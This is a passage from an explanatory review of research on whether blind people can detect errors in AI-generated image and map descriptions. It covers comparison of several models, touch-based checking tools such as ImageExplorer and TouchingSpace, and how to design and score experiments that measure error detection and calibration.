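Participants doubted a single description mostly because it lacked detail, which accounted for 13 of the 24 flags. Tentative language accounted for five and past experience with AI for four. One person wondered why the description of a graph didn't mention the horizontal axis, and another complained that the description of a medicine omitted the dosage and ingredients. Both complaints were about completeness rather than accuracy. People who treat thin descriptions as unreliable may also trust detailed ones too much, as the evaluators of long answers seemed to do.

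When people had several descriptions, they flagged almost nothing but inconsistencies. Inconsistency was the reason for 97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the merged version. Other reasons accounted for four and six flags, compared with 24 when people had one description. The descriptions still contained vague and tentative passages, but participants hardly ever cited them, so comparing descriptions seems to have replaced other kinds of suspicion.

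Relying on agreement between models is a weakness when they all make the same mistake. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about whatever appeared under "agreements". The summary would have placed a shared error under that heading, where users would be least likely to question it. To measure the risk, researchers would need to count the false claims listed as agreements and find out how many people believed them.

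Comparison also caused some false alarms. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map of ancestry because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. A busy map contains more than any one description can cover, so a description that leaves out Romania doesn't contradict one that includes it. The summary listed such details separately from disagreements, but several participants still treated them as suspect.

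Counting matching answers can also mislead because several may come from the same model. In one of the researchers' examples, three models each gave three answers about what a coffee table's top was made of. GPT-4o answered marble all three times, Claude answered glass all three times, and Gemini answered marble twice and wood once. That makes 56% marble, 33% glass and 11% wood, but these percentages are shares of the nine answers, not the chances that each material is correct. Claude's three matching answers show that it was consistent, which is much weaker evidence for glass than the same answer from three separate models. Participants could also choose to hear which model had given each answer, and on average they ranked this option highest. It lets listeners notice when a model repeats itself, but one participant pointed out that they then have to keep track of which model gave which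 answer.

Touch could settle some of these disagreements. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said he could have told by holding it, and would then have been biased against the model that got the shape wrong. This is a sensible use of disagreement, because the person learns what to feel for. But a model's answer about the shape is only a partial guide to whether it read the label correctly, since it can get the shape wrong and the dose right.

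### Scepticism without calibration

Perceived reliability fell from 5.78 with one description to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the merged version, and every difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues describe this as helping users calibrate their trust, but they measured a fall in trust, which is better calibration only if people had trusted the descriptions too much before and did not end up trusting them too little.

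Participants may have trusted the single descriptions too much. Before the task, they rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7, but they then rated single descriptions of deliberately difficult pictures at 5.78. The two questions were not identical, but people who could sense the difficulty would probably have rated these descriptions lower than AI descriptions in general.

The study can't show whether 3.93 was about the right level of trust, because every picture was difficult. A well-calibrated user would trust descriptions of difficult pictures less and keep trusting descriptions of easy ones. Models rarely mention exactly the same details, even for a clear photo of a can of soup, so a summary of an easy picture might still list details that only one model mentioned. If that lowered trust by the same two points, the tool would make people doubt correct descriptions.

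Trust was 0.83 points lower with the merged version than with the list, although both came from the same nine descriptions. Participants therefore responded to how visible the disagreements were as well as to how many there were. A designer could probably lower trust further by putting the disagreements first, without adding any evidence.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. The list was much less popular, with the same average rank as the single description (3.07 out of 4), so the paper's conclusion that people strongly preferred every form of comparison is too broad. Thirteen participants said the list gave them too much to process. At 200 words a minute, nine 100-word descriptions would take four and a half minutes to hear, which is longer than the time limit, though many screen-reader users listen faster.

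The summary saves this time, but adds another model that can make mistakes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro merged two conflicting facts, the user would wrongly hear that the descriptions agreed. Comparing descriptions also suits still pictures better than live video, where the researchers expect there would be too little time to read the variations aloud.

### Exploring a picture by touch

Users can also check a caption by exploring the picture it describes. ImageExplorer, an iPhone app developed at the University of Michigan, summarizes an uploaded image with a caption, tags and a list of objects. According to the university's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*, users can then move a finger across the screen to hear what is in each area. The first layer contains whole objects, such as a person, and the second contains their details, such as what the person is wearing.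 Sounds guide the finger, and the app tracks users' progress so that they don't miss anything.

A user can compare these pieces with the caption. Someone who heard the 2017 tweet of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage described as "man doing a skateboard trick", and then found a woman and a crowd under their finger, would have had reason to doubt the caption. *Beyond Being Accurate* summarizes a 2022 study of ImageExplorer in which exploring images this way made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Greater scepticism alone does not show that they could tell wrong captions from right ones.

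ImageExplorer offers a second opinion on a caption by giving labels and their positions in the photo. The user's finger feels only a flat screen, and the labels, like the caption, come from computer vision models working on the same photo. If one model mistakes otters for a bear when it writes the caption, another may well label the same area "bear". Exploring by touch can therefore reveal a contradiction between the caption and the labels, but not an error they share. The University of Michigan's listing of inventions for companies to adopt overstates this by calling it "independent verification of captions".

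Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) note in *ImageAssist* that exploring an image by touch gives blind people more control over how they experience it but takes a lot of work. They built tools to reduce that work, including a menu of the areas in an image and a beacon that guides the finger to the chosen area.

People who used ImageExplorer in daily life did not touch most of the objects in their pictures. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 12 months after the app's release on the App Store, 371 users uploaded 651 images and explored them 694 times, or fewer than two explorations per person. They found 39.1% of the objects in the first layer and 30.3% across all layers. If one first-layer object contradicted the caption, and users were no more likely to touch it than any other, they would have missed it about six times in ten. Many may have stopped once they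 had what they wanted, since nobody had asked them to look for errors.

### A map that users can check with a finger

TouchingSpace, which Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to let blind people check an AI's spoken statements by hand as they hear them. The same surface provides both the answer and the means of checking it. The system describes maps, not photographs.

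The system turns a laptop trackpad into a map of everything within 400 metres of a chosen place. Each point on the pad always stands for the same point on the map. A hum grows louder as the finger approaches a building or other mapped place. When the finger crosses its boundary, the pad vibrates and a voice names the place. The user can hold down a key at any time to ask a question, and a voice agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers. If the agent says that the market is to the east, the user can check by sliding a finger east.

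Before the study, the researchers checked the agent's answers to 393 questions against the map data and found that 83.0% were correct. The agent did best on whether a place was on the map (98%) and on direction and distance from the finger (95% or more), so its accuracy on the remaining questions combined must have been below 83%.

Fourteen blind and low-vision people, aged 23 to 81, then explored a map of a place they had chosen. Eight moved a finger over the map to check something the agent had told them, and ten found something by finger and then asked about it. One was told that a market lay to the east, moved a finger east until the pad announced it, and asked which place the agent had measured from. Another moved a finger across the gap between two buildings, judged it to be "about a block", and asked for the distance in feet.

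Checking by touch can also lead to mistakes. The AI correctly told one participant that four places lay to the northwest. The participant swept a finger over one of them without counting it and said, "It's supposed to be up here, but it's not." Afterwards, they couldn't say whether they or the AI was at fault. People feel the same uncertainty about their photos.

Five participants received an answer that conflicted with what they had felt or remembered. Four kept their own view, but they weren't always right. One correctly believed that a store the agent had called online only had a physical location, because they had been there. Another misunderstood a correct direction and trusted their memory of walking the route instead. The fifth doubted their own memory. Keeping one's own view is therefore a poor measure of error detection, because people can also do so when the agent's answer is correct.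 Participants explored and asked questions freely, so the study has no fixed set of wrong answers from which to calculate a detection rate.

The map is better evidence than ImageExplorer's labels because it comes from geographic data, not from a model's interpretation of a picture. If the agent misstates a direction, the user can feel the mismatch on the pad. But the agent also works from that data. If a shop is missing from the data, the user won't find it on the pad, and the agent may also say it doesn't exist. The user would need knowledge from outside the system, such as having shopped there, to notice the mistake.

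Users could not check every answer by touch, either. Thirteen of the 14 participants asked about things like opening hours, menus, prices and restrooms, which have no position on the pad. The agent could search the web for this information, but users had to trust its answers or look them up elsewhere. One participant caught an error of this kind because they had eaten at the restaurant and knew its béchamel was not vegan.

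Catching an error did not necessarily reduce trust. The participant who knew about the store called the mistake ordinary, compared it to a glitch in Google Maps or Siri, and still trusted the agent. Another said they had never considered whether they trusted it. A third found that the map closely matched a place they knew, then asked the researchers, "can I count on this for a place I don't know?" The researchers' test suggests that they mostly could for directions and distances, but a good match between the map and a familiar street was no evidence that opening hours or menus would be accurate.

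## How to design a test that separates perceived from actual accuracy

TouchingSpace could not calculate a detection rate because participants asked their own questions and so met different errors. A test that measures detection has to give every participant the same descriptions, some of them wrong, and ask for a judgment on each one. Each study described so far used some of the steps below, but none used all of them.

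### The procedure

Suppose researchers want to know how well blind people detect errors in an app's descriptions of packaged products. They could proceed as follows:

1. Buy the products and record what each one is from the package itself, since a photo may hide the answer.
2. Choose products in pairs that feel the same, and write one description for each product. Give each participant one product from each pair, with either its own description or its partner's.
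3. List the facts a user would need about each product, and mark which of them each description includes.
4. Tell participants that some descriptions will be wrong, but not which ones or how many.
5. After each description, ask what the participant would do next: use the product, check it themselves or ask a sighted person.
6. Ask whether the description is right or wrong, and how likely it is to be right, from 0% to 100%.
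7. If the participant chose to check, let them do so and then ask for both judgments again.
8. Give no feedback until the last description is over, then explain every error.

Researchers ask participants whether they would use the product before asking whether the description is right, because the second question makes people more likely to doubt it. Participants will soon learn to expect the second question, so researchers could also run some sessions with only the first and compare how often people choose to use the product.

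The test should also fix the stakes, since they affect what people do. Suppose participants earn 10 points for using a correctly described product, lose 30 for using a wrongly described one, and earn 5 for asking a sighted person. Using the product then earns more points on average than asking only if the participant is more than 87.5% sure the description is correct. Someone who is 70% sure and uses it anyway takes a poor risk, which a rating of belief alone would not show. When a participant chooses to ask, the researcher records the choice but withholds the answer until the end of the test.

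With long descriptions, researchers should also ask participants which detail they think is wrong. A participant might reject a description of a medicine because they doubt the colour of the box, when the actual error is in the dose. Counting that rejection as a caught error would inflate the detection rate.

The checklist records completeness separately from truth. For a medicine, it might contain the name, strength, dose, expiry date and warnings. Blind advisers should help to write it. Researchers mark each fact as true, false or missing, and participants say in a separate question whether they got what they needed. Chen and colleagues also asked about information coverage and trustworthiness separately. Both descriptions in a pair should cover the same facts. Otherwise participants may reject the shorter one for leaving something out, and the researchers will mistake this for error detection.

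### Descriptions that are right once and wrong once

Swapping descriptions within a pair solves the problem of matching right and wrong ones. Take two sealed boxes that feel identical, one of peppermints and one of pickle-flavoured mints:

| Product in the participant's hand | Hears "peppermints" | Hears "pickle-flavoured mints" |
|---|---|---|
| Peppermints | Right, and sounds likely | Wrong, and sounds odd |
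| Pickle-flavoured mints | Wrong, but sounds likely | Right, but sounds odd |

Each description is right for one box and wrong for the other, so the right and wrong descriptions have the same length, wording and plausibility across the test. The table also includes a correct description that sounds wrong, which the 2017 experiment on tweets lacked. A participant who rejects every description that sounds odd will catch half of the errors but also reject half of the correct descriptions, so the results will show that they can't tell right descriptions from wrong ones.

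Each participant should hold only one box from the pair, because hearing both described as "peppermints" would reveal an error, as happened with the LaCroix cans.

### Planted errors or natural ones

Hong and Kacorri used natural errors, the ones their app made on participants' photos. Natural errors are realistic, but each person hears a different set, and a good app may make hardly any in an hour. Planting errors lets researchers control their number and type, but they may include mistakes that no real app would make. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Seven of the experiments simulated the AI, and Raees and Papangelis warn that people may behave differently with an unrealistic system than with a real one.

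Researchers can avoid much of this problem by collecting real errors and replaying them. They could run a current model on blind people's photos of the products, keep the wrong descriptions, and find products for which those descriptions would be right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method with an AI that judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that its real errors made up half of the advice people saw.

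### The ethics of planting errors

Planted errors are false statements that participants may be unable to check, so researchers should tell them before they agree to take part that some descriptions will be wrong. The wording could follow *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, whose participants used a planning aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. The instructions explained what kinds of mistake the aid could make and whether they would be fairly common or occasional, but didn't give the exact rate.

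This warning makes the test less realistic because it makes people more alert to errors. But hiding the errors completely would be hard to justify when participants rely on similar apps for food and medicine.

The test must not put participants at risk of harm if they believe an error. The packages should be sealed or have dummy contents, and participants can "use" a product by putting it in a box marked as ready. Researchers should take every product away afterwards and never plant an error about a participant's own medicine or a hazard in the participant's path.

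In the debriefing, researchers should go through each wrong description and give the correct one in a form that participants can keep, such as braille or an accessible document. They should also identify the errors that nobody could have caught by touch, since blind users are prone to blame themselves for an app's mistakes. They should explain that the error rate was artificial, because someone who learns that 15 of 40 descriptions were wrong might otherwise stop using an app that helps them. Participants should then have the chance to withdraw their data, because they did not know until then what the test involved.

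### Why percent correct misleads

A user who catches most errors can have a lower percent correct than one who catches none. If 10 of 200 descriptions are wrong, a user who accepts all 200 is right 95% of the time. A user who catches eight of the ten errors but rejects 12 correct descriptions is right 186 times, or 93%.

Averaging the detection rate with the share of correct descriptions accepted gives a fairer comparison. The first user scores 50%, the average of 0% and 100%, and the second scores 87%, the average of 80% and 94%. But this treats the miss rate and the false alarm rate as equally important, which may be wrong for medicines. A study should therefore always report both the detection rate and the share of correct descriptions accepted. Readers can also use these to calculate d′ and bias, as for the grocery experiment.

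### How the error rate changes vigilance

The share of wrong descriptions in a test can affect how often people catch them. Most of the evidence comes from sighted people looking for something rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, but found the same cancers when half did.

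*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. Even when one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

People's judgments depend on how common they think the targets are. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the test images and mixed in other images that came with the right answer. When the share of cancerous cells in these extra images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the test images but raised more false alarms. Feedback during a test of descriptions could shift people's judgments in the same way, so it should wait until the end. Practice trials also matter. *Check the box!* cites evidence that people who experienced a system's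 errors in training checked its output more afterwards.

Planted errors may also help people catch natural ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised detection in the remaining displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. For some students, the extra displays were scattered through the task and all contained a T, while for the others they came in one block in the middle and only half did. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and helped only with similar targets. If descriptions work the same way, planting wrong flavours would make people better at noticing other wrong flavours, but not necessarily wrong expiry dates.

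The order of errors may matter too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an AI coding agent. Some of the bugs planted in its code passed the automatic checks, and others visibly failed them. People caught a hidden bug in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an absurd description, such as beans announced as strawberries, could put people on their guard for the next one or two. Researchers should randomize the order and record what came before each error.

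The error rate is hard to choose. At a realistic 5%, a participant would have to judge 400 descriptions to hear 20 wrong ones, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. At 25%, 80 descriptions would be enough and would take less than three hours, but people would probably be more alert than they are at home. One solution is to test groups at different rates, such as 10% and 40%, and measure how much detection changes. If detection falls sharply at the lower rate, researchers should not apply the result from the higher rate to everyday use.

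### Scoring confidence

Two common scores for comparing confidence with accuracy both require probabilities. Answers such as "very certain", which Hong and Kacorri collected, can't be converted into percentages without guesswork. Each probability must also be the chance that the description is right, so if a participant is 90% sure that a description is wrong, the probability is 10%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a description is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the description is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

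Epping and colleagues calculate expected calibration error by first sorting the answers into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The error in each bin is the gap between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The final score is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Suppose three users each hear ten descriptions, eight right and two wrong:

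| User | Stated probability for the eight right ones | Stated probability for the two wrong ones | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For user B, the calculation runs as follows:

- Brier score: each right description adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. The total is 0.40, and dividing by 10 gives 0.04.
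- Expected calibration error: all the descriptions rated 90% were right, a gap of 0.10, and none of those rated 40% were, a gap of 0.40. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

User A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the wrong descriptions from the right ones. User B has a higher calibration error but can tell them apart, and would catch both wrong descriptions. The Brier score reflects this ability and calibration error doesn't, so the Brier score is the better choice if a study reports only one of these measures.

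The Brier score and expected calibration error can both mislead. If only 5% of descriptions are wrong, a user who reports 95% confidence every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent, without detecting any errors. Researchers should compare each person's score with the score for that constant answer. Expected calibration error is unreliable when each bin has few answers. If a perfectly calibrated user rates five descriptions at 80%, exactly four will be right only about 41% of the time, and any other result looks like miscalibration. Epping and colleagues had 750 images to spread over ten bins. A study with 40 descriptions per person would need to use fewer bins or pool people's answers.

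### Measures that need the user's own answer first

Schemmer and colleagues argue that a final decision can't show whether someone used AI advice well, because the person may have agreed with the AI all along. Their participants therefore classified each hotel review on their own, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. The researchers calculated two measures:

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
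- Relative self-reliance looks at cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Participants who saw advice without explanations kept a correct answer 72% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). When their own answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they switched to it only 30% of the time (relative AI reliance).

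In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before seeing the advice. A blind person holding a sealed box of mints often can't tell the flavour. She could guess between two flavours, and half of her guesses would be right by luck. If she guessed right but then accepted the wrong flavour from the app, the measure would count this as a failure to rely on herself, even though her first answer was only a guess.

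An expiry date causes a different problem because she would almost never guess it exactly. There would be few or no cases from which to calculate relative self-reliance, yet her relative AI reliance would be a perfect 100% if she accepted every date the app gave, right or wrong.

Older measures don't require people to answer before they get the AI's advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, which is the rate of missed errors in the two-by-two table. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, which is the rate of false alarms. Raees and Papangelis criticize these measures because they don't show whether a person recognized an error in the advice or in their own judgment. For blind users, this is a smaller problem than making them guess first.

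Before giving the description, researchers can still ask participants what they know from touch or memory, as long as "no idea" is an acceptable answer. They could then calculate Schemmer and colleagues' measures for the products that participants could identify. They should ask this about only some of the products, because answering first may change how people judge the description. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that answering first could make errors easier to detect.

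### What 12 people can show

In the grocery experiment, the 12 participants had a mean detection rate of 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard error is 0.32/√12, or 0.092. With a sample this size, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors (0.20) either side of the mean, from roughly 0.29 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with blind users catching fewer than a third of such errors or more than two-thirds.

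One person's judgments are not independent of each other, and neither were one person's ratings in the tweet experiment. Someone with some sight or a good sense of touch will tend to catch several errors. With the spread seen here, the 82 judgments provide about as much information as 29 judgments from 29 different people would. Treating all 82 as independent would give much too narrow an interval, from 0.36 to 0.57.

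Giving each person more descriptions would help little. If each person heard about seven errors, chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variance between people, and real differences between them account for the rest. Even with unlimited descriptions, a test with 12 people would give an interval of about 0.31 to 0.67.

The analysis has to allow for each person judging several descriptions. The simplest way is to compare one detection rate per person. Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether participants caught bugs at different rates right after a visible failure and later on. Treating each participant as a unit gave a p-value of 0.046. Treating the tasks as independent gave 0.023, which makes the same evidence look stronger than it is. A multilevel model goes further and estimates differences between people and between products at the same time. Products can differ as much as people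 do. In the coding study, the share of hidden bugs caught ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. A study with three or four pairs of products could therefore get a very different answer if it used other pairs.

If the standard deviation between people stays at 0.32, a study needs about 42 participants to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 160 to estimate it to within five. A study comparing two groups, such as users of two different apps, needs about 72 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Testing both apps with the same people would usually require fewer participants. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, but most recruited crowdworkers or other members of the public. Blind participants are harder to find, so a large study would probably need several research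 groups to use the same products and procedure.

The test would also need enough people at each level of vision. Only three of Hong and Kacorri's participants were totally blind. With the same spread in detection rates, a 95% interval for three people would cover every possible rate.

### What sighted comparison groups can show

Testing sighted people with the same products in hand can show whether the errors were visible on the package. If they catch nearly all the errors, blind participants probably missed errors because they could not access the evidence. If the sighted group also misses many, inattention or over-trust must explain some of the misses. People can miss errors even when they can inspect everything. In the coding study, programmers could read all the code but failed to fix the hidden bug in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution 4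 or 5 out of 5.

Blindfolding sighted people removes the visual evidence but doesn't give them a blind user's experience. They have had little practice at identifying packages by touch or following fast synthetic speech, and they have never relied on a description and later found out it was wrong. An experienced blind user might catch errors that they miss.

Sighted people who aren't shown the photo or product can help find confusing wording in a pilot, but Huh and colleagues' results suggest they are poor substitutes for blind people in rating plausibility. Blind people who are not in the main test should provide those ratings.

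If blind and sighted groups perform differently, blindness may not be the cause, because the groups may also differ in age, hearing or experience with AI. Researchers who want to improve an app can learn more by comparing blind people with one another. For example, they could give half of them a second photo of each product and measure whether that half catches more errors without rejecting more correct descriptions.
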